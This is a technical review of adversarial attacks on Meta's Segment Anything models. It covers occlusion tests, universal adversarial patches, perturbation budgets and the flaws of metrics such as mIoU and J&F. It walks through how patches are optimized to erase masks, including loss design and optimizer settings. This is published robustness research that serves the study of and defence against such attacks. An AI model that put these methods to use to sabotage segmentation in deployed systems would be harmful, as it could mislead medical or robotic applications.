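# Adversarial patches and imperceptible perturbations against promptable image segmentation models

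## How promptable segmentation works and how attacks on it are measured

Image segmentation divides a picture into regions, pixel by pixel. In the classic form, semantic segmentation, a model gives each pixel a label from a fixed list such as road, car or sky. In promptable segmentation, which needs no fixed list, a user clicks on an object, draws a box around it or, with the newest models, types its name, and the model returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to that object. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces the field from semantic segmentation to promptable models. Meta introduced the promptable task in April 2023 with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), extended it to video with SAM 2 in 2024, and added named concepts with SAM 3 in November 2025.

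An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model fail. The alteration can be a conspicuous square or a faint change spread over the whole image. Researchers had studied such inputs for image classifiers for years before SAM existed. About a month after SAM's release, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published *ATTACK-SAM*, which they believed to be the first comprehensive study of adversarial examples against it.

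### One image through SAM

When a user clicks on a man's striped shirt in a photograph, three networks handle the request. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes each of them.

The image encoder runs first and does nearly all of the computing. SAM rescales the photograph so that its longer side measures 1,024 pixels, pads the shorter side, and passes the result through a Vision Transformer, a network that divides the image into squares of 16×16 pixels and combines information across them using a mechanism called attention. The encoder outputs the image embedding, a 64×64 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. Most layers apply attention only within windows of 14×14 squares, while four apply it across the whole image. Those four layers matter for attacks because they are the main way, within the encoder, that something in one corner of an image can alter the features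 of an object in another.

The prompt encoder is tiny by comparison. It turns a click into a vector of 256 numbers that combines the click's position with a learned marker for "foreground", or for "background" if the user is marking an area to exclude. A box becomes two such vectors, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right. SAM also accepts a rough mask as a prompt. In 2023, text prompts were only a preliminary experiment.

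The mask decoder brings the two together. It has two layers, and in each layer the prompt vectors first attend to one another, then to the image, then pass through a small network, after which the image cells attend back to the prompt vectors. The decoder then enlarges the grid fourfold, to 256×256, and computes from a special output vector a set of weights $w$. With $e_{ij}$ for the image features at position $(i,j)$, the last step is a plain product:

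$$y_{ij} = w \cdot e_{ij}, \qquad \text{mask} = \{(i,j) : y_{ij} > 0\}$$

The number $y_{ij}$ is the logit, the model's raw score for that pixel. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of one half, so the mask contains exactly the pixels that SAM scores as more likely object than not. A pixel with a logit of 0.1 and one with a logit of 12 both belong to the mask and look the same to the user. Zhang and colleagues report in *ATTACK-SAM* that background pixels often have logits around −10, which gives some idea of how far an attacker has to lower the logit of a confidently masked pixel before it resembles background.

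A click on a shirt is ambiguous because the user may want the shirt or the man wearing it. SAM therefore produces three candidate masks for a single click (roughly whole, part and subpart), estimates how well each one fits the object, and by default returns the one with the highest estimate. The returned mask can therefore change either because the logits change or because the ranking of the candidates changes while the candidates themselves stay much the same.

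Meta separated the encoder from the decoder for speed. The decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation, so an application can encode a photograph once and then use the stored embedding to answer each click in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. This also means that if an attacker has corrupted the embedding, the decoder uses the corrupted version for every click.

SAM can also run without a user. To build its training data, Mintun and colleagues placed a grid of 32×32 points over each image and kept only the masks that passed a set of filters. One filter removed masks whose fit the model itself estimated to be low. Another removed masks that changed noticeably when the threshold moved from −1 to +1. An attacker needs to change less of the model's output in such a pipeline, because a mask is discarded once its estimated fit drops below the filter's limit, even if no pixel's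 score has crossed zero.

### What SAM 2, SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 added

*SAM 2* (2024) extended the task to video by giving the model a memory. According to the survey *SAM2 for Image and Video Segmentation* (2025), a memory encoder condenses each predicted mask and the features of its frame, a memory bank stores the results, and a memory attention module uses them to adjust the features of the current frame. A user can thus click on a dog in the first frame and get its mask in the following ones. A corrupted frame can cause errors in the masks of later frames, but clean frames stored before the attack can also help keep those masks correct.

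According to *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), a study of SAM 3 on remote-sensing images, SAM located objects from points and boxes but could not segment a "striped cat" from the words alone because it had no representation of meaning. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) added a detector that takes a short noun phrase, or a box around an example, and finds every matching object in the image. The detector shares an image encoder with a tracker in the style of SAM 2. The whole model has about 850 million parameters, including some 450 million in the image encoder and 300 million in the text encoder.

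The detector works with 200 candidate slots, which the designers call object queries. Each query proposes a location and a score for how well the thing there matches the phrase. Carion and colleagues found it hard for one query to do two jobs at once: judging whether there is a striped cat in the picture at all takes context from the entire image, while drawing its outline takes attention to one spot. They handed the first job to a separate component, the presence token, which outputs a single probability that the named concept appears anywhere in the image. The final score of each query is a product:

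$$p(\text{query matches}) = p(\text{query matches} \mid \text{concept present}) \times p(\text{concept present})$$

Suppose three cats score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the first factor. Multiplying by a presence score of 0.95 gives final scores of about 0.86, 0.76 and 0.67. If the presence score drops to 0.05, all three final scores fall below 0.05, and a system that keeps only confident detections will return nothing, even though the queries still located every cat.

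Attackers cannot exploit the presence score for every type of prompt. When a point or box marks one particular object in a single frame, SAM 3 fixes the score at 1, since the user has already established that the object is there. SAM 3 also accepts boxes as exemplars, in which case it uses the concept detector to find everything similar, rather than outlining only the marked object as it does when the box is a visual prompt. A robustness figure for "box prompts" on SAM 3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which role the experimenters used.

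The newest version as of October 2026 appears to be SAM 3.1, which Meta released on March 27, 2026 as a drop-in replacement for SAM 3. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) announcement, it tracks up to 16 objects in one pass, where SAM 3 needed a separate pass for each, and doubles the speed from 16 to 32 frames per second on one H100 processor for videos with a moderate number of objects. The update concerns video efficiency, and Meta announced no new defence against manipulated inputs.

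### What an attacker wants when there are no labels

Against a classifier the goal is simple to state. The image $x$ has a correct label $Y$, and the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model's error on that label as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \text{loss}\big(f(x+\delta),\, Y\big)$$

An attack on an image classifier can make it label a photograph of a cat as "dog". SAM outlines the cat without assigning a class label $Y$, so the attacker has to define failure in terms of the mask.

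The most obvious attack removes the mask by pushing the logits of the object's pixels below zero. This was the basic goal that Zhang and colleagues set in *ATTACK-SAM*. An attacker can also enlarge the mask by pushing background logits above zero, so that it spreads over the object's surroundings. A more demanding goal is to replace the mask with one the attacker chooses. They tried three kinds of replacement: a hand-drawn shape at a random place, the mask from a different click on the same image, and a mask from another image. Removal and enlargement resemble untargeted attacks on classifiers, where any error will do, and replacement resembles a targeted attack.

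SAM 3 again has something like a label, because "Is there a yellow school bus in this picture?" has a right and a wrong answer. An attacker can try to get a "no" when the bus is there. The architecture also allows the reverse, a confident "yes" for an object that isn't there, but attacks so far have more often aimed to make real objects disappear.

Whatever the goal, the attacker must choose a quantity inside the model to alter, and this choice largely determines which prompts the attack will affect.

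An attack on the encoder's features alters the image so that its embedding differs as much as possible from that of the original. The attacker needs no prompt, because SAM's encoder finishes before any prompt arrives, and the attack affects the results for all prompts to some degree. However, the attacker has less control over the resulting mask because the calculation doesn't include one, and a sufficiently informative prompt may still produce a usable outline from the distorted embedding.

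An attack on the mask logits targets the model's output directly, which makes it the natural choice for removing or replacing one specific mask. But the attack has to be computed with a prompt, and the resulting change to the image may fit that prompt too closely to work for a click elsewhere.

Only SAM 3 and its successors have a presence score. Every detection of a named concept depends on this single number, which makes it an attractive target. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an attack that targets both the presence score and the scores of the individual queries.

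### What the attacker knows and how much may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the error. The two standard methods are FGSM, which follows the gradient in one step, and PGD, which takes many steps. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, and typically prepares the image on another model and hopes that it also works on the target.

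White-box access is a realistic assumption for this family of models. Meta released SAM under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download and inspect it. Getting the *SAM 3.1* weights from its model page requires a login and an agreement to share contact information, which is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. Anyone who runs the published model unchanged should assume that attackers can compute its gradients. A company that has retrained the model on its own data is less exposed, though how much less depends on how well attacks transfer from the published model to the retrained one.

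Access to the weights is separate from knowledge of the prompt, but the literature sometimes conflates them. *ATTACK-SAM* lists attacks on unknown prompts under the black-box setting, even though the perturbations in that experiment come from SAM's own gradients. It seems clearer to reserve "black-box" for missing weights, because an attacker may have downloaded SAM and still not know where a user will click. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, who has the open SAM 3 weights and public datasets and wants one fixed change that works on videos and prompts not used to prepare it.

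An attack without any limit would be trivial, since one could replace the photograph with a black rectangle. Researchers therefore impose a budget, and there are two quite different ways to do it. One can limit how much each pixel changes, or how many pixels change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \#\{k : \delta_k \neq 0\} \le K$$

Imperceptible perturbations are subject to the first limit. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and *ATTACK-SAM* uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$ by default, so the attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can do this to every pixel, which means more than three million values on a 1,024×1,024 image with three colour channels.

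Adversarial patches fall under the second limit, with the added condition that the altered pixels form one connected region. A patch of 100×100 pixels covers slightly under 1% of the same image. Each value inside the patch can be anything from 0 to 255, and the rest of the image is unchanged. The two budgets can't be converted into each other, so comparing the strength of a 1% patch with that of a perturbation of 8/255 requires running both against the same model on the same images.

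The figure of 8/255 is also a convention, which *ATTACK-SAM* took from earlier work on vision models. It is only a proxy for what people can see, because noise of eight intensity levels is invisible in foliage but can be visible on a clear sky. The budget usually applies to the image after it has been resized for the model. SAM preserves a photograph's proportions and pads it to 1,024×1,024, while SAM 3 resizes it to a square, usually 1,008×1,008, without preserving its proportions. The two models therefore receive different grids of pixels from the same altered file, in addition to any difference in their weights.

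### Scoring an attack

Nearly all studies report intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number in at least one of them. Identical masks score 1 and masks without overlap score 0. The average over many cases is the mean IoU, or mIoU. Two other measures separate wrongly added pixels from missed ones. Precision is the share of the attacked mask that lies inside the reference mask, and recall is the share of the reference mask that the attacked mask still covers.

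Suppose SAM's mask for an object covers 1,000 pixels on the clean image. After the attack, the mask covers 60 pixels, 54 of which lie inside the original mask. The two masks together cover 1,000 + 60 − 54 = 1,006 pixels, so the IoU is 54/1,006, or 0.054. Precision is 54/60 = 0.90 and recall is 54/1,000 = 0.054. Precision is high even though the attack removed most of the original mask, because most of the few remaining pixels lie inside it. The table compares this case with four other hypothetical outcomes for the same object.

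| Attacked mask | Pixels | Shared with the clean mask | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remnant | 60 | 54 | 0.054 | 0.90 | 0.054 |
| Shrunk to a fifth | 200 | 200 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Enlarged fivefold | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Moved to another object | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same IoU but show opposite failures, since the mask misses most of the object in one and also covers the surroundings in the other. Readers cannot distinguish these failures if a paper reports only mIoU. The average also hides how the damage is spread across images. An mIoU of 0.5 can come from an attack that halves the overlap on every image, or from one that destroys half of the masks and leaves the rest untouched.

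Because a click can refer to more than one object, a low IoU doesn't always mean that an attack has produced a bad mask. If the man in a photograph takes up 10,000 pixels and his shirt 3,000 of them, an attack that only switches SAM's output from the man to the shirt produces an IoU of 0.30 against the clean mask. That score suggests severe damage, even though the shirt is outlined well. Mintun and colleagues dealt with the same problem on clean images by also reporting an "oracle" score, which uses whichever of the three candidate masks best matches the reference. Reporting this score on attacked images would show whether the correct mask was lost or only ranked lower among the candidates.

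Studies are hard to compare mainly because they use different reference masks. *ATTACK-SAM* compares the attacked mask with the model's own mask on the clean image, so the score without an attack is always 1.0. Mintun and colleagues, who measured accuracy rather than attacks, compare SAM's masks with the reference annotations of 23 datasets. Zhou and colleagues' attack study also appears to use an outside reference, because SAM 3 scores only 68.48% on videos and 87.54% on single images without an attack (text prompts, on Meta's SA-Co dataset).

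An attacked mIoU of 0.30 therefore means a loss of 0.70 on the first scale and about 0.38 on the video scale of the last study. Subtracting the baseline does not make the two scales fully comparable. If the clean mask was already wrong, removing it barely lowers the mIoU against an outside annotation but counts as a complete success against the model's own output. The two kinds of mIoU should not be ranked together. One can compare attacks with some confidence within a single study, on the same images and with the same reference.

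SA-1B, the dataset of 1.1 billion masks that Meta published with SAM, is a common source of test images, but its ground-truth masks include ones that SAM generated without an annotator drawing them. Mintun and colleagues used a special version of the model for this, with a three-layer decoder and longer training. A study that scores attacks on SAM against the SA-1B masks is therefore comparing the model's output with that of a closely related version, and its clean baseline will probably look better than it would against outlines drawn by people.

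## Covering parts of the image without an attacker

A patch can harm a segmentation by hiding what lies behind it, and its pixels may also mislead the model about the rest of the image. Occlusion tests mostly measure the first effect, because nobody has optimized the covering material to cause errors.

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Robustness of SAM*. They drew 100 images at random from SA-1B, divided each into blocks, and replaced a random 10, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the blocks with Gaussian noise. They prompted SAM with a point and, as in *ATTACK-SAM*, used SAM's mask of the original image as the reference. When SAM returned several masks, they appear to have counted the one most similar to the reference, which somewhat inflates the scores. They repeated the test with the three sizes of SAM's image encoder, ViT-B (base), ViT-L (large) and ViT-H (huge).

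The table gives their mIoU values. The last column is an addition that shows what a model would score if it outlined exactly the part of the object that is still visible.

| Blocks covered | ViT-H | ViT-L | ViT-B | Perfect outline of the visible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.893 | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.608 | 0.543 | 0.523 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.566 | 0.601 | 0.470 | 0.40 |
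| 80% | 0.229 | 0.104 | 0.227 | 0.20 |

SAM's performance drops only slightly when a tenth or a fifth of the blocks are replaced. This tolerance also matters for defences that mask suspicious regions. Replacing 40% of the blocks does more harm than adding Gaussian noise to the entire image at the highest of five strengths, which left ViT-H at 0.731 on the same images.

The scores do not fall steadily as more of the image is covered. ViT-H and ViT-B do better with 20% covered than with 10%, and ViT-L does better at 60% than at 40%. There is no obvious reason why hiding more of an image would help, so these rises are probably chance, given 100 images, random blocks and no reported spread. ViT-H, the largest encoder, is not always the most robust, since ViT-L scores higher than it at 10% and 60%.

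In the first version of the paper, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues reported a significant decline from 60% occlusion onwards. In the third version, from September 2023, they reported it only at 80%. The five ViT-H scores are the same in both versions, so only the interpretation changed. Neither interpretation fits the scores especially well. ViT-H loses 0.316 between 20% and 40% occlusion, which is earlier than either version places the decline. It then loses only 0.042 between 40% and 60%, and 0.337 between 60% and 80%.

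### Hidden pixels and covered clicks

Part of the decline may occur because the reference mask still includes the pixels hidden by the noise, rather than because the model makes a mistake. Suppose the reference, SAM's mask on the clean image, covers 1,000 pixels and noise replaces 400 of them. A model that outlines the remaining 600 pixels perfectly gets an IoU of 600/1,000, or 0.60. If the noise covers a share $r$ of the object, no mask confined to the visible pixels can score above $1-r$.

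ViT-H is within 0.03 of that line at 10%, 40% and 80%. We would expect this from a model that leaves out the noise and gets everything else right, but an average alone can't confirm it. At 20% and 60%, ViT-H is well above the line, so at least some of its masks must have extended across noise blocks.

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues do not say what happens when noise covers the prompted point. If they chose the blocks without regard to the point, noise covered it in about 20% of cases at the second level and 80% at the last. In those cases, SAM had to guess which object the user meant from a click on noise. The 20% result limits how much a covered point can have lowered the score at that level. Even if every image with a visible point had scored a perfect 1, the images with a covered point would have needed to average about 0.62 for ViT-H to reach 0.923. So either SAM copes fairly well with a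 covered click when most of its surroundings are visible, or the points stayed clear of the noise. At 80%, the scores don't show how much of the drop comes from hiding the object and how much from hiding the prompt.

Scattered noise is also an odd substitute for real occlusion. Removing small blocks across an image leaves parts of the object's outline visible on every side. A person standing in front of a car hides one connected part of it, adds new edges, and may be what the user wanted to select. *Segment Anything, Even Occluded* (2025) comes closer by placing one complete object in front of another. Its purpose was to train a model to include hidden parts in its masks, and for such a model the full outline is the right reference. When trained only on covered objects, the model tended to return the object behind even when the prompt was for the one in front.

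### A surgical tool in front of a polyp

Ho, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Tool*, tested SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3 with a scoring method that separates visible from hidden pixels. They took 636 colonoscopy images with known polyp outlines from three public datasets and covered part of the polyp, either by pasting in a photographed surgical instrument, randomly scaled and rotated, or by cutting out a rectangle. They kept an image only if the covered share of the polyp fell into the intended range of 0–20%, 20–40% or 40–60%.

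They then compared each mask with the whole polyp, its visible part and its hidden part. They used the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two masks' sizes. It runs from 0 to 1 like IoU but is higher for the same pair of masks. For example, an IoU of 0.60 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.75. The table shows the results for box prompts on the largest of the three datasets, with the tool covering 40–60% of the polyp. MedSAM is a version of SAM retrained on medical images.

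| Model | No tool | Whole polyp | Visible part | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.884 | 0.567 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| SAM 2 | 0.907 | 0.651 | 0.730 | 0.410 |
| SAM 3 | 0.928 | 0.631 | 0.748 | 0.304 |
| MedSAM | 0.709 | 0.607 | 0.281 | 0.787 |

MedSAM looks almost as robust as SAM 3 when scored against the whole polyp, but less robust when scored against the visible part, because its mask lies largely on the instrument while SAM 3's mostly stays off it. With half of the polyp hidden, a perfect outline of the visible half would score only 0.67 against the whole, so SAM 3's 0.631 is near the maximum for a model that segments only what is visible. Scoring against the full outline, as in the 2023 test, penalizes a model for leaving out the hidden part.

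SAM 3 had the highest visible-part score under heavy tool occlusion on all three datasets, at 0.724, 0.748 and 0.801, compared with 0.388, 0.505 and 0.554 for the original SAM. Both models were prompted with a box around the complete polyp, which roughly marks where the hidden part ends. With a single click instead of a box, SAM 3's scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Ho and colleagues placed both the click and the tool near the middle of the polyp and, like the 2023 group, do not say whether the tool could cover the click.

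Some individual results are hard to trust. With clicks and cut-out rectangles on the largest dataset, SAM 3's visible-part score falls from 0.81 to 0.43 and then rises to 0.89 as the covered share grows. Different images passed the filter for each range of coverage, and some ranges may contain few images. The averages over models and datasets are more reliable.

The covering material matters even when nobody designed it to do harm. At 40–60% coverage with box prompts, the three SAM models averaged a visible-part score of 0.799 with a blank rectangle as the cover, but only 0.649 with a surgical tool. At 20–40% coverage, the tool was slightly less harmful than the rectangle.

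### Objects that vanish from a video

In video, the target may disappear completely and come back somewhere else. In benchmarks that test this, the model usually gets the correct mask for the first frame and has to follow the object from there. The standard score, J&F, averages the IoU of the predicted and correct masks (J) with the agreement of their outlines (F), here on a scale of 0 to 100.

Ding, Ying and colleagues (2025) collected for *MOSEv2* 5,024 videos in which objects are often occluded or disappear. They put the average occlusion rate at 47.0%, against 36.4% in their earlier MOSE dataset and 20.6% in the older DAVIS benchmark. The large SAM 2 model, without further training, scored 90.7 on DAVIS, 74.5 on the first MOSE and 50.7 on MOSEv2. Training it on MOSEv2 raised the last score only to 50.9.

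Occlusion explains only some of that fall. Compared with the first MOSE, MOSEv2 also has about twice as many similar-looking objects around each target, more tiny targets, and scenes shot at night, in fog or under water. Ding and colleagues also scored the occluded objects separately, using a slightly stricter version of J&F. A smaller SAM 2 got 43.5 on these objects and 43.1 on the whole validation set, so the occluded objects were no harder than average.

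A clearer weakness appears when an object returns. The large SAM 2 model scored 63.4 while the target was absent, when the right answer is an empty mask, and 27.8 after it came back. No method that started from a correct first mask scored above 34.9 on reappearance. Developers still add components to SAM 3 for such cases. For example, *OAMVOS* (2026), an entry in a MOSE competition, uses a separate procedure for small objects that reappear, which bypasses SAM 3's own selection of memories.

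SAM 3 did better than SAM 2 in tests by Hong, Park and colleagues (*When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3*, 2026), though the standard score, J&F, barely reflected its ability. They assembled 200 videos in which the target is visible in only about 20% or 40% of the frames because it is hidden or out of the picture. SAM 3 scored 78.7 on the 20% group, while a program that always returns an empty mask scored 80.0.

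The reason is that an empty mask counts as perfect on every frame without the target. Hong and colleagues split the score into its parts:

$$\text{J\&F} = \tau\, p_1\, s + (1-\tau)\, p_0$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of frames in which the target is visible, $p_1$ the share of those frames in which the model returns any mask, $s$ the quality of these masks, and $p_0$ the share of frames without the target that the model correctly leaves empty. For SAM 3, roughly, $\tau = 0.2$, $p_1 = 0.89$, $s = 0.84$ and $p_0 = 0.80$, so the first term contributes 0.15 and the second 0.64. About four fifths of the score therefore comes from frames without the target. SAM 3's masks were good when the target was visible, but it also drew a mask on about a fifth of the frames without the target.

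Hong and colleagues propose computing the overlap over the whole video at once, which gives the empty masks a score of 0. When the target is visible in 20% of frames, SAM 3 scores 56.0 on this measure and SAM 2.1, an updated SAM 2, scores 46.7. At 40%, the scores are 72.7 and 60.5. If an attacker erased every mask in the 20% group, SAM 3's standard J&F would rise from 78.7 to 80.0, so a total failure would look like a small improvement in a study that reported only J&F.

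The robot system *SAM2Grasp* (2025), which uses SAM 2 to follow the object to be grasped, still succeeded in 77% of attempts with 40% of the frames completely blacked out and in 66% with 60% blacked out. Its developers credit SAM 2's memory. Two other systems' success rates fell to nearly zero at 40%, which supports that explanation, although comparing whole robot systems doesn't isolate the memory's effect. A robot can also succeed with a rough mask, so the success rates are weak evidence of how accurate the masks were.

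### From random covering to an optimized patch

Take one image, one click and one region to cover, and let $\text{IoU}(z)$ be the overlap that remains when the region has the content $z$. If $z^*$ is the content that an attacker has optimized, the harm due to the optimization itself is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{noise}}\big[\text{IoU}(z)\big] - \text{IoU}(z^*)$$

The first term is the average result with random noise in the same region. Without it, one can't tell how much of a patch's effect comes from its design rather than from covering part of the image.

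The 2023 experiment gives a rough value for that term. With 10% of the blocks covered, the three encoders kept an mIoU between 0.878 and 0.915. If a patch well below that size drove the score close to zero on similar images, lost pixels alone would probably not explain the drop. The experiment is therefore a useful comparison for patch results, including those that Zhang, Qiao and colleagues reported in the third version of the paper.

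Covering 10% of an image with random blocks of noise is not a matched control for an adversarial patch, because the two differ in more than optimization. In a 1,024×1,024 image, the blocks cover about as many pixels as a square 324 pixels wide, ten times the area of a 1% patch. They are also spread over the image, while a patch is one connected piece. Random blocks hide part of nearly every object, whereas an attacker can put the patch directly over the click or beside the object, leaving the object fully visible. A patch beside the object hides none of its pixels, so the right baseline is probably close to 1, and any large drop has to come from how the patch alters features elsewhere in the image.

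A control would keep the images, clicks, patch size and position fixed and change only the patch's content. The patch could be filled with random noise, a flat colour, or the optimized patch's own pixels in shuffled order, which preserves its colours but destroys its structure. The controls should also include an ordinary object, since the surgical tool did considerably more damage than the blank rectangle at high coverage. If experimenters compare a patch only with noise or a blank square, they may attribute damage to the optimization that any conspicuous object would have caused in the same place.

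## Visible adversarial patches

Adversarial patches began as an attack on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Tom Brown and colleagues optimized a small region of pixels that an attacker could add to almost any picture. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) credits that work with showing that such a patch can dominate a classifier's prediction regardless of the rest of the scene. An attacker can therefore prepare a patch before seeing the victim's photograph. If a printed copy works too, the attacker can stick it on a wall or a car and doesn't need access to the image file.

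Zhang, Qiao and colleagues applied the method to SAM in the third version of their robustness study, which also contains the occlusion test described above. They believed they were the first to try a patch on SAM.

### Training a patch against SAM

The patches are universal, meaning that one patch should work on any image. The procedure ran as follows:

1. They fixed a location for the patch and a size between 0.5% and 5% of the image.
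2. They filled that region with random noise.
3. They pasted the patch into 500 images from SA-1B, ran SAM on each image with and without it, and measured how similar the two results were.
4. They changed the patch's pixels to reduce the similarity, using Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each pixel value to its recent gradients. They used a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 passes over the images.
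5. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the patches on 100 other images.

The learning rate illustrates how freely a patch's pixels can change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Adam's first step at a rate of 0.1 moves each value by about 25 levels on the 0-to-255 intensity scale, which is about three times the maximum change allowed for a perturbation limited to 8/255.

With $y$ for the result on the clean image and $\tilde y$ for the result on the patched one, the loss is the negative cosine similarity:

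$$L(\tilde y, y) = -\frac{\langle \tilde y, y\rangle}{\|\tilde y\|\,\|y\|}, \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde y, y)\big]$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because of the minus sign, $L$ is −1 for an ineffective patch and rises towards 1 as the results diverge. The attacker wants to maximize $L$, but most optimizers minimize by default, so a programmer would give Adam the cosine similarity without the minus sign. Minimizing $L$ instead would train a patch that preserves SAM's result.

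Zhang, Qiao and colleagues call $y$ the model's output when they define the objective, but describe the loss as comparing "features". Comparing outputs would favour different attacks from comparing features. Suppose an object fills 5% of the image with logits of 8, and the background has logits of −10. Erasing the mask by lowering the object's logits to −10 reduces the cosine similarity of the logits only from 1 to 0.92, because most of the image hasn't changed. Raising the background to 8 while leaving the object alone reduces it to −0.92. A loss on the logits would thus favour extending the mask across the image over removing it. With point prompts the masks shrank, which fits a comparison of encoder features better but doesn't prove that the loss used them. If it did, the same patch could work for both point and box prompts, since the encoder runs before any prompt is processed.

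### What the patches did to points and boxes

The table gives averages over the three seeds. The reference is SAM's own mask on the clean image, so a harmless patch would score 1 in every column. The side lengths are for a square patch in a 1,024×1,024 image.

| Patch area | Side in pixels | Point: mIoU | Point: precision | Point: recall | Box: mIoU | Box: precision | Box: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
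| 0.5% | 72 | 0.054 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.208 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 102 | 0.025 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 2% | 145 | 0.051 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.043 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 3% | 177 | 0.051 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.154 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 4% | 205 | 0.050 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.049 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 229 | 0.055 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.084 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

When the prompt is a click, the smallest patch harms segmentation as much as one ten times larger. Precision is high because the little that SAM still segments belongs to the object, but SAM misses the rest of it, as in the remnant example above.

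Box prompts fail differently from clicks because most of the predicted mask falls on the background. For an object of 1,000 pixels, the averages with the 0.5% patch correspond to a mask of roughly 1,900 pixels, of which only about 525 lie on the object. These averages suggest a mask larger than the object, although the paper's example images show shrunken masks for boxes too. With the 2% patch, the mIoU is about as low as with a click, and the mask would be about 230 pixels, some 170 of them outside the object. These pixel counts are only a guide, because averages of ratios can't be turned into typical masks exactly.

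Zhang, Qiao and colleagues do not explain the difference between the prompts. A plausible reason is that a box marks the object's extent, while a single click does not. If the patch has made the object harder to distinguish from its surroundings, the decoder may still return a mask in the area of the box. This would also account for the higher mIoU of boxes with the smallest patch. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a box might also lead SAM to outline the patch itself when the patch lies inside the box.

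### Do size and location really not matter?

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues conclude that a patch's size and location have little effect. Their results with point prompts are consistent with this for size. The six averages lie between 0.025 and 0.055 with no trend, and the spread between seeds is 0.014 to 0.021. But the smallest patch already removes nearly everything, so a larger one could do little more. Testing whether size matters would require shrinking the patch until the attack began to fail, for example to 0.1% of the image, or 32 pixels a side.

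The box results contradict the conclusion. The 0.5% patch leaves an mIoU almost five times as high as the 2% patch. The 3% patch is also much weaker than the sizes on either side of it, leaving an mIoU of 0.154 compared with 0.043 and 0.049. The spread between seeds at these sizes is only 0.006 to 0.013, so seed noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

The numbers after the ± signs in the paper are almost certainly standard deviations, although they are described as variances. They can't be variances because the paper gives 0.0535 ± 0.0175 for point prompts at 0.5%, and three scores that average 0.0535 and cannot be negative have a variance of at most 0.0086.

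Read as standard deviations, they support the comparison of the box results above.

The claim about location is supported by even less evidence. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues mention low variation "across different locations", but they give no results by location, and the spreads in their tables measure variation between seeds. If each seed had its own location, the tables cover three locations per patch size. If all seeds of a given size shared one location, the 3% patch could be weak because its location was unfavourable, which would contradict the claim. The researchers also don't report how often the patch covered the clicked point.

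Their selection method somewhat favours the attack. They took the lowest mIoU for each seed and averaged the three minima. This is legitimate if they chose the patches on the training images, since an attacker would also keep the best patch from a training run. Choosing them on the 100 test images would overstate their strength on new images. The selection could easily obscure differences of a few hundredths between sizes, but it couldn't plausibly make a harmless patch appear to reduce mIoU to 0.05.

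The experiment has no control with a random patch of the same size. The occlusion test partly makes up for this: SAM kept an mIoU of about 0.9 when noise covered twenty times the area of the smallest patch, so hidden pixels don't explain the collapse. The tests don't show how much damage an ordinary bright sticker would have done in the same place.

Such a control can change the reading of a result considerably. Shrestha and colleagues placed simulated decals on the roofs of vehicles seen from the air and compared each optimized decal with an ordinary design of the same size. One of their models was CLIPSeg, which segments whatever a text prompt names. With the prompt "a car", it lost 56% of the vehicles it had found before when they carried an optimized decal, but it also lost 33% when they carried the ordinary one. More than half of the apparent success came from putting any object on the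 roof. (They had optimized the decal on two other models, so a patch made for CLIPSeg itself might do better.)

### How a small square can affect distant pixels

A 72×72-pixel patch covers about 20 of the 4,096 squares into which SAM's encoder divides the image. To erase a mask elsewhere, the patch has to influence squares it doesn't touch, which the architecture allows in at least two ways.

One runs through the four encoder layers that apply attention across the whole image. In such a layer, each square receives a weighted average of information from all squares, and the weights depend exponentially on a score for each pair. Suppose that $n$ of $N$ squares belong to the patch and that their scores exceed all the others, which are equal, by $s$. The patch then receives this share of the weight:

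$$\text{share} = \frac{n\,e^{s}}{n\,e^{s} + (N-n)}$$

With no score advantage, a 0.5% patch gets 0.5% of the weight. It needs an advantage $s$ of about 5.3 to get half the weight, while a 5% patch needs about 2.9. Ten times the area therefore lowers the required advantage by only 2.4 points, which would fit the finding that size hardly matters under point prompts.

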